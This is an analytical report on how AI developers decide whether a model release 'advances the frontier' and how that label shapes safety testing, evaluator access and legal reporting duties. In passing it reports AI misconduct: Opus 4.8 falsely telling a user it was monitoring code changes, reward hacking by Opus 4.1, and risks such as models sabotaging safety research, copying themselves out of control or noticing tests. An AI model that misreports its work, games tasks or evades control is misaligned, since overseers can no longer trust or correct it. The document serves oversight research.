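Pachocki's argument assumes that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring them out. GPT-4's base model, for example, could already make good use of written reasoning, and OpenAI later developed that ability into its reasoning models. If this is right, perplexity gives an early indication of what a model could do after more work, including things nobody has tested. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects that by then current methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will be better at noticing when someone is testing them.

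Perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model has. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the same point in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi.

#### The weaknesses Pachocki lists

One of the four weaknesses Pachocki names is that developers train on different data and test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. The choice of text matters even among one company's models. He notes that scores on code are a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

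Perplexity also does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove accuracy. For example, suppose a model gives 99% probability to each of 99 routine tokens of a program, but only 1% to the single token that decides whether the program works. Its log-perplexity is 0.056, an excellent score, but the program it writes will probably fail.

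Perplexity also misses progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

The last weakness is that perplexity has an unknown floor. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so no model can reach zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.5, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed 16% of the avoidable error, while the smaller drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23%. A developer could therefore describe a large gain near the floor as negligible.

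#### Outside replies

Most of the replies that Zvi Mowshowitz collects welcomed the publication but doubted parts of the measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR said perplexity was natural to track and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for slowing development but thought it much better than compute, because much recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible because OpenAI had little held-out data. He objects that perplexity omits at least half of what makes a model capable and that scores from different model families are hard to compare.

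Part of that difficulty comes from the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total error on a 1,000-byte file, 240, where total error is the sum of −ln p over all tokens. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other's cuts it into 250, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.96, though they predicted the file equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total error in bits by the length of the text in bytes. Both models would get about 0.35.

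Microsoft avoided this problem for its own model by testing MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokenizer. It reported 0.819, which Suleyman said put the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies rarely produce directly comparable figures, and Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's test data a special case.

#### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

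Mowshowitz read OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But GPT-5.2 is far ahead on Epoch's index, where it scores 153.8, 28 points above GPT-4's 125.8.

The most likely explanation is that perplexity measures the base model, while the index measures the finished model after post-training, with time to reason. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

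The chart may also understate the progress. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it did not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer makes fewer, longer tokens, later models would look worse per token than they are. This might partly explain why the models look so close on the chart, but it could hardly hide a gap as wide as the one on the index.

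A claim about what people can do with GPT-5.2 should be based on tests of the finished model, so perplexity alone cannot show that a release "does not advance the capability frontier". It can, however, provide evidence of an advance. If a developer's new base model has much lower perplexity than any before it, modest benchmark results may only mean that the developer has not yet brought out what the model can do.

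### Models with different strengths

A single number also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary across skills. Suppose two existing models score (80, 40) and (40, 80) on tests of biology and programming, and a new model scores (75, 75). Its developer could truthfully say that it sets no record on either test, even though no existing model was good at both skills.

Suppose one older model has an 80% chance of completing a biology step and a 40% chance of completing a programming step, another has the reverse, and a new model has a 75% chance at each. If a job needs one step of each kind, and success at one does not depend on success at the other, either older model completes the job 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4) and the new one 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). If a user can give each step to the older model that is better at it, the chance of success is 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and the new model adds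 nothing. The new model is therefore an advance for jobs that mix the two skills too closely to split up.

The new model averages 75 and each old one averages 60. An old model would have a higher weighted average only if its better skill counted for more than 87.5% of the total. Another test, which economists would call Pareto dominance, is whether any one existing model is at least as good as the new one on every skill. None is, so by this test the new model extends the frontier.

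Real releases are uneven in this way. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted by the programmer and AI writer Simon Willison, thought that the mid-priced GPT-6.1 Terra was probably better than GPT-6 Astra at technical communication, similar on vision and computer use, and a bit worse on most other things. "Does not advance the frontier" would be a fair summary of Terra overall, but it would be wrong about technical communication. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing a separate verdict for each field, as Anthropic partly did when it compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5.

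### Test settings and cost

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tasks and manages its tools and memory. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at any moment. A rival that scored 80% would be well ahead of Astra or well behind it, depending on which of Astra's two results was used for the comparison.

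The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is better for ranking models under equal conditions, but 99.9% is more informative about what Astra can do for a skilled user. Reasoning time creates a similar ambiguity. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that the usual grid of launch scores is misleading because it ignores how long each model is allowed to reason.

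Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort used to find out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which biases a comparison towards "no advance" if the developer tried harder with the older model and towards "advance" if it tried harder with the new one. This can happen by accident. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could handle a million, and it had to rerun the tests on Opus 4.6.

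A score above the old record is enough to show an advance, even if poor elicitation held it down. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers had little time, so Anthropic described their results as a lower bound. If a lower bound falls below the old record, it cannot rule out an advance, since more effort might have raised the score.

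If a new model matches the best existing one at a tenth of the price, the highest score stays the same, but a customer can buy ten times as much work. Sometimes the customer can also use the saving to get a better result. For example, suppose an expensive model solves a problem 75% of the time, and a cheap one solves it 30% of the time at a tenth of the cost per attempt. Ten attempts with the cheap model cost the same as one with the expensive model, and they have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent and the customer can recognise a correct answer. Repeated attempts by one model tend to fail in the same way, so the real gain would be smaller.

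A developer can deal with both problems by stating the budget used in the comparison. "No more capable at any price" is a stronger claim than "no more capable at the standard setting", because a model that is no more capable at the standard setting may well be the best in the world at $1 per task.

### How large a difference counts

Suppose a developer gives an old and a new model 200 tasks each, all independent. The old model solves 60% and the new one 62%. The standard error of the difference is

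√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −8 to +12 points. It includes zero, so the developer can correctly report "no significant difference". But the data are also compatible with a gain of 10 points, which most people would call an advance.

A test this small often misses large gains. If the new model's true success rate were 70%, it would show no significant difference nearly half the time. A developer hoping to report "no significant difference" therefore has an incentive to run few tasks.

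Medicine has a better method, the non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Researchers state beforehand how much worse would be acceptable (the margin), and the treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that margin. A developer claiming no advance would instead state beforehand the largest gain it considers negligible, then show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain is below it.

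With a margin of 5 points, the result above does not rule out a meaningful advance, because the interval reaches almost 12. The developer would need to test each model on about 2,000 tasks before an observed gap of 2 points counted as evidence of no meaningful advance. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows the interval. Suppose that on a shared set of 200 tasks, the new model solves 14 that the old one fails, and fails 10 that the old one solves. The gap is again 2 points, but the interval shrinks to between −3 and +7, which is still too wide for a 5-point margin.

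The developer also has to choose the margin before it sees the results, and give a reason for it. It could express the margin in time. For example, 3 points on the AECI is less than three months of progress at Anthropic's rate before Mythos Preview. For a dangerous skill, a smaller margin makes sense if a few points could decide whether a complicated attack succeeds.

A narrow confidence interval doesn't show that two models are equally capable if the benchmark is too easy. If both solve 98% of 200 tasks, they will pass a test for a difference of less than 5 points, even if one is far stronger on harder problems.

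Small gains can also add up. Suppose a model must beat its predecessor by 5 points to count as an advance. If each of five releases gains 3 points, none counts, yet the last is 15 points better than the original. Statisticians call a similar problem in drug trials "biocreep". The remedy is to keep comparing new models with the same earlier model until one clearly exceeds it.

### Checking a claim from outside

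An outsider who wants to check that a release does not advance the frontier needs:

- the comparison model, and whether internal models count;
- the measure, including how the developer weighted different skills;
- the margin, with evidence that the developer chose it before seeing the results;
- the elicitation effort for both models, including harness, reasoning time, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on;
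- the raw results for each task, since percentages alone do not allow a paired comparison.

A system card usually covers some of this. The missing parts are often what the company has commercial reasons to keep secret, such as results for internal models. Until recently, outsiders had to take the company's word for those.

METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, was an exception. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. METR was free to say whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's access also let it compare public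 and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and it concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

While METR was still working on its study, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators more permanent access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November report, but under the new arrangement it can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR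 employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly describe the removals and say whether it considers them justified.

UA.News describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was at the bottom, where it did narrow reviews and needed Anthropic's permission to publish. Its position may have changed since. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), which reports on a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists SecureBio, METR and the consulting firm Accenture as embedded evaluators with "employee-like access".

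Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and question the staff, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That should let them find out things a reader cannot verify from a system card: whether a stronger internal model exists, whether the staff tried as hard with the new model as with the old one, and whether anyone changed the margin after seeing the scores.

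The public still depends on what the evaluators publish. In a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains perplexity figures for Anthropic's models like those OpenAI released, though he says he has no private information. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish such figures, but he thinks the company may be unable to do so before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

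## What the label changes in developers' safety reviews

Under a developer's safety framework, whether a new model needs a fresh assessment usually depends on how much more capable it is than earlier ones. If a developer finds that a release does not advance the frontier, it may be able to skip some tests and rely on existing results. How much it skips varies between companies and has changed over time.

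### When Anthropic's policy calls for a fresh assessment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold during training, and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. For example, a developer that doubles its computation and adopts a method that gets the same result from half the computation has raised effective compute fourfold.

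By August 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.1, the policy required comprehensive testing only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated. Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model that meets neither condition. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met neither and described the tests it ran as voluntary.

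This rule kept the same baseline until the next comprehensive assessment, which guarded against small gains adding up unnoticed. If Anthropic had released two updates in a row, each with 2.5 times the effective compute of the model before it, only the second would have needed comprehensive testing, because its effective compute would have been 6.25 times the baseline.

Under version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports, each covering all of its models at the time. If it releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports, it must publish a discussion, in the system card or elsewhere, of how the new model changes the analysis. The policy used to require testing after a large gain in capability, but the wording Anthropic now quotes in its system cards requires this discussion without prescribing any particular test. Anthropic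 still tests its models, but this rule gives it more freedom to decide how.

The word "frontier" can also limit a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 system card by adding "frontier" to a commitment about future models that exceed Opus 4.5, so that the commitment matched its original wording. A model could therefore exceed Opus 4.5 and still fall outside the commitment if it was not a frontier model.

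### Opus 4.7: significantly more capable, but not an advance

According to a Chinese translation of the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic found the model significantly more capable than Opus 4.6 but concluded that it did not advance the company's capability frontier.

Both can be true because they compare Opus 4.7 with different models. Opus 4.6 was the strongest model in Anthropic's latest Risk Report, while Mythos Preview, announced nine days before Opus 4.7, was stronger than both Opus models. Opus 4.7 scored between them on Anthropic's AI research tests. When asked to speed up language model training, Opus 4.6 achieved an average speedup of 34 times, Opus 4.7 about 41 times and Mythos Preview about 62 times. In the compiler task, they passed 65.8%, 71.1% and 77.2% of the complex tests, respectively.

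Because Opus 4.7 was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how it affected the Risk Report, which it included in the system card. The finding that Opus 4.7 did not advance the capability frontier could not remove that duty, but it did affect how much new evidence Anthropic gathered for the discussion.

Anthropic had already published a risk analysis of Mythos Preview, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), but it covers only harm the model might cause by acting on its own, not the misuse of a model to make weapons. This may be why Anthropic still used Opus 4.6 as the baseline for Opus 4.7.

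Six weeks later, in the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic quoted the duty differently, as applying to a model significantly more capable than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks". Those models included Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.8 would not trigger the duty, and Opus 4.7 probably would not have either. Anthropic published an analysis of Opus 4.8 anyway, noting that it may do this voluntarily.

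The card's section on recent policy changes mentions only one relevant change, a new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Either Anthropic left out a change to the trigger, or the two cards quote different provisions. If the trigger did change, a comparison claim could remove the duty in May, even though it had no effect on the duty in April.

The newer wording also protects less against small gains adding up, because every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed becomes part of the baseline, even if the analysis relied mostly on older tests. The regular Risk Reports cover every model, so they should eventually reveal any build-up.

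The capability thresholds are a separate set of triggers that depend on what a model can do, not on how far it has improved. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi writes that if Mythos Preview did not set off the policy's triggers, Opus 4.7 presumably should not either. That reasoning works for capability thresholds, because a weaker model should not cross one that a stronger model has not reached, but not for the duty to publish, which Opus 4.7 triggered by beating Opus 4.6.

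Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several important benchmarks in Anthropic's launch chart. Anthropic could rely on evidence about its own stronger model while releasing one that outperformed its rivals' leading products on those tests.

### Which tests Anthropic dropped

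#### Chemical and biological weapons

The largest cuts were to tests that need people. Anthropic ran its full set of tests for chemical and biological weapons on Mythos Preview, including expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. It also ran uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help.

For Opus 4.7, Anthropic omitted the uplift trials but still had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red-team the model. The biology experts scored the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. Six gave it a 2, two gave it a 3 and one was undecided between 1 and 2. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model can help with known weapons. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave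 a model a 4, Anthropic would treat that as a sign that it may be able to help create new weapons.

Testing Opus 4.7 produced useful information even though the model did not advance the frontier. The experts generally found it less worrying than Mythos Preview, as Anthropic expected. But two of them thought some of its abilities at the design stage deserved continued monitoring, and several noted skills that met or exceeded their expectations.

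For Opus 4.8, Anthropic dropped the experts too. It said it "limited our evaluations to automated assessments" because the model did not push the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. It ran no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons, and instead inferred the chemical risk from the experts' earlier work on Mythos Preview, its automated biology tests and an organic chemistry test.

Anthropic had to rely partly on those automated tests to decide that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier in this field, and the results were mixed. In nine general life-science evaluations, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did worse on seven. Two of its results in the automated biological-risk tests were also higher than Mythos Preview's.

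One test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. The grading script scored Opus 4.8 as evading the screening for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thinks the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it does not use the test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

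In the other, models rank RNA sequences by how well they will work. Opus 4.8 did slightly better across the full set, with a correlation of 0.786 between its predictions and the true values, compared with 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Among the top 5% of sequences, however, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. Anthropic argued that the second measure matters more because a laboratory would develop only the best candidates.

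That is a sensible argument, but Anthropic's account suggests it added the second measure because of the first result. A developer that can reinterpret an inconvenient score has some control over whether a release gets the label, and therefore over whether it needs more testing. Anthropic could have reduced this concern by asking a few of the Mythos Preview experts to test Opus 4.8 on the two disputed skills.

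#### AI research

Anthropic also reused evidence about how far its models could automate AI research. It had asked staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of the 130 replies was about four times as much, though Anthropic had little confidence in the exact figure. In a second survey, one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools.

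Anthropic did not repeat these surveys for Opus 4.7, because the model was less capable overall. It also skipped one of its internal suites of AI research tests. To illustrate Opus 4.7's shortcomings, it took examples from Mythos Preview, which staff had used for longer. Anthropic reasoned that a weaker model's shortcomings would be at least as bad.

Anthropic again ran no survey for Opus 4.8. It had concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold for automated AI research because it had seen no sustained doubling in the speed of progress due to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic wrote that "both conclusions carry over directly" to Opus 4.8, since it was the weaker model.

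But Anthropic did collect new examples of failure for Opus 4.8, from about 5,600 sessions in which staff used the model. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring proposed code changes when nothing was monitoring them. Anthropic gathered more new evidence of this kind about Opus 4.8 than about Opus 4.7, even though it did less to test Opus 4.8 for weapons risk.

### Which tests it kept

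Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 fills more than 70 pages. The company monitored use of the model within the company, audited its behaviour in simulated conversations and examined its internal activity. Capability rankings are not much help in such an assessment, because they do not measure how a model tends to behave. Opus 4.7, for example, showed more misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's audit than the more capable Mythos Preview.

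Wider access also led Anthropic to analyze more risks. Its *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview covered six ways the model might cause harm, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. It left out harms that depended on outside use, because only a small number of customers had access. Opus 4.8 was open to everyone, so Anthropic added two more risks, including that the model might undermine research at other AI developers.

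The label did not reduce safeguards either. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 strong protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons, as it had with other recent models. It introduced new cybersecurity safeguards with Opus 4.7, even though thezvi describes that model's cybersecurity abilities as roughly similar to those of Opus 4.6. By default, the new system blocks prohibited uses and high-risk requests that could serve attack or defence, and it allows lower-risk ones. thezvi calls this a dry run for Mythos.

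Outside testing also continued. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, examined Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that UK AISI tested Opus 5's alignment and cybersecurity skills.

*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes cybersecurity results that differ on how much weaker Opus 5 is than Mythos 5. UK AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once it had gained access, much like Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. Simply ranking the two models would have missed the similarity that the outside test found.

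Anthropic had made much broader cuts for Opus 4.1 the year before. It did only a lightweight alignment check, tested single responses to harmful requests only in English, ran a subset of its cybersecurity tests and arranged no new testing by government partners. Even with this reduced review, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. On some tests, however, it was slightly more prone to reward hacking, which means using a loophole to pass a task without doing the intended work.

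The Opus 5 card contains the clearest general statement of Anthropic's practice. For some models that do not advance the capability frontier, Anthropic may omit "high-effort forms of investigation like uplift trials", because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

A review may be short because of time pressure as well as the label. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to comment on a draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7. According to *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, in the newsletter natural20, the model described an assessment assembled "under real time pressure", with less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. Under that pressure, it might have gathered less evidence whatever it called the model.

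### OpenAI: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI described two models as "not frontier" within seven weeks in 2025, but documented them very differently.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, it said in the first version of the system card that the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4.5 was its largest language model yet, but said it did worse than its reasoning models on most tests for dangerous capabilities. TechCrunch reported that the company removed the "not a frontier model" sentence within hours.

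Despite the original wording, OpenAI had tested GPT-4.5 in every risk category of its Preparedness Framework and published the results on the day of release. METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, also tested it. The framework then in force called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after major algorithmic breakthroughs. A much larger new model would have needed testing under that rule whatever OpenAI called it.

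OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and said it would not publish a separate one because the model was not frontier.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for explaining what safety testing a company has done. No law required them at the time, but OpenAI had described them to governments as an important part of its approach to accountability. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a safety report more important because more capable models can pose greater risks.

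OpenAI published a new version of the Preparedness Framework the day after it released GPT-4.1. The revised framework applies to a new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards reports do not address. OpenAI gives several examples:

- frontier models that it plans to release;
- agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, including important ones used only inside the company;
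- major changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

Calling a model "not frontier" does not automatically exempt it from OpenAI's safety review. A small update can still be covered if it turns out to be much more capable than expected, so OpenAI has to run at least some tests on models with this label.

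Nor does a modest update mean lower protections: OpenAI carried GPT-5's High rating in biology and chemistry over to GPT-5.1.

On 14 May, a month after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT and launched its Safety Evaluations Hub. On this website, the company reports how its models handle harmful requests, attempts to bypass their safeguards, factual questions and conflicting instructions. Heidecke said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. He concluded that its safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model.

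The hub addressed part of the criticism by letting outsiders compare GPT-4.1's everyday safety with that of other OpenAI models. But it included no results on whether GPT-4.1 could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Even if OpenAI tested for this privately, readers had no results to check against the claim that the model posed no new frontier risk.

OpenAI could have given readers evidence for Heidecke's comparison with very little extra work, by publishing a page that compared GPT-4.1 with o3 on the same tests. It published a system card for o3, with detailed results on dangerous capabilities, two days after GPT-4.1 came out.

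### Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro

A developer can also delay documentation for reasons unrelated to capability. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it called the model its most intelligent yet, but labelled it "experimental" and did not publish a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. Google wanted feedback from a limited release before making the model generally available. She said the company had already done safety testing and red-teaming and would publish the documentation with the general release.

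Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after release. Critics told TechCrunch that it contained too little detail to show whether Google had kept its safety commitments. The first version did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, though Google later added more information.

Google's reason would make more sense for a test with a few hundred users than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it opened to paying subscribers on the first day and to free users within a week. The risks of misuse depend on how many people can use a model and what it can do, and removing the "experimental" label changes neither. Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as an advance but left it undocumented for three weeks, so missing safety reports are not limited to models called "not frontier".

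### Eight releases compared

The table compares what developers claimed about eight models with what they published about dangerous capabilities. "Reused" means the developer relied on results from another model.

| Release | Developer's wording | Safety document | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | "Not a frontier model", later removed | System card at release | New tests in all framework categories | METR and Apollo Research |
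| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | "Experimental", but Google's most intelligent model | Model card after about three weeks | Little detail at first | None named in the first card |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | "Not a frontier model" | No system card; some safety results a month later | None published | None reported by OpenAI |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | "Incremental improvements" | Short addendum | New automated tests only | Government tests reused from Opus 4 |
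| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "Our most capable frontier model to date" | System card and *Alignment Risk Update* | Full set, including experts and uplift trials | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Does not advance Anthropic's frontier | System card at release | New automated tests and expert red-teaming; staff surveys reused | Yes, in several risk areas |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | "Does not advance the capability frontier" | System card at release | New automated tests; expert findings reused | UK AISI and Andon Labs |
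| Opus 5, July 2026 | "Not more capable overall" than Fable 5 | System card at release | New automated tests, with further evidence about Mythos 5 | UK AISI |

The best evidence that the label reduces testing is Anthropic's statement that it skipped expert red-teaming for Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance the frontier. The comparison with Mythos Preview fits that explanation. But Opus 4.7 had the same label and still received expert red-teaming, so the label alone does not determine how much testing a model gets.

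OpenAI called both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 "not frontier", but it published extensive safety results for GPT-4.5 and no system card for GPT-4.1. Company policy, model size and the time before release may all matter more than the label.

The table cannot show how much testing these models would have received without the label, because developers choose both the description and the tests, often for the same reason. A company that expects a small improvement will probably plan fewer tests and describe the release modestly. It may also choose the modest description because it wants to release the model quickly, and the table would look the same in either case.

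The published record is incomplete too. A blank entry for GPT-4.1 means only that OpenAI did not publish results, and it may still have run tests. Eight well-known releases are also a poor sample of the industry because they exclude many small updates that received little attention.

Developers could learn more by setting each model's testing plan before deciding how to describe the model. They could also fully assess a random selection of the releases they consider minor. If these assessments rarely turned up anything new, that would be evidence that the lighter reviews were adequate, while frequent new findings would show that those reviews were missing too much.

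### The case for lighter reviews of small updates

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic announced nine new models or pairs of models. Running uplift trials and recruiting weapons experts for every one would have been expensive, and the best experts have time for only so many careful assessments.

Suppose a developer has enough experts for ten full assessments a year. It thinks an assessment of a major new model has a 20% chance of changing its safeguards, and an assessment of a small update has a 1% chance. Using all ten on major models would change its safeguards twice a year on average, compared with once every ten years if it used them all on small updates. The developer should therefore test the major models first.

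Lighter reviews also free staff to improve the tests. Anthropic said it had prioritised more informative tests for novel weapons over upgrading its older biology tests. Early results from the new tests made it somewhat more confident that its existing models had not crossed the higher threshold. Developing such tests could be more valuable than repeating one that no longer distinguishes between recent models.

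An extensive review can delay safety improvements. Opus 4.1's 25% reduction in cooperation with extreme misuse is the kind of change a developer should release quickly. If every small update required months of expert testing, the company might hold such improvements until its next major model.

These arguments depend on the developer being right that the update is small. The 1% estimate in the example has to come from cheaper tests and from experience with similar models. That estimate is less reliable when the training method is new, the automated tests give conflicting results, or many more people will have access to the model. In those cases, a few days with outside experts may be justified even if a full uplift trial is not.

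The burden of testing doesn't justify publishing nothing either. A developer that decides older results cover a new model can explain which results it is reusing and why, and list the tests it skipped. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.1 in a 22-page addendum, most of which reported new automated tests. A developer that had run no new tests would need far fewer pages.

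## What laws count as a frontier model and as a new release

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, and the European Union starts from a similar test, so a developer cannot exempt a model from the law by calling it "not frontier". The developer does use its own judgement to decide whether an update differs enough from the previous version to need a new public report.

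### California

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters crosses the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

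This definition does not depend on capability. A mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would meet it, but a record-breaking one trained with 9 × 10^25 would not.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Post-training could therefore push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not, as the law firm Cooley points out in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses another 10^25 for post-training before the first release. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model. If the developer adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning a year later to improve the model's coding, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 and the updated model is a frontier model.

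#### When a developer must publish a report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use, plus the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack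 or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A system card that contains the required information meets the requirement.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for development or evaluation does not count, and neither would use only by the company's own staff. A release to selected customers, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview, would normally be a deployment. If the developer later opens that model to everyone without changing it, the wording does not clearly require a second report, because the model has already been deployed.

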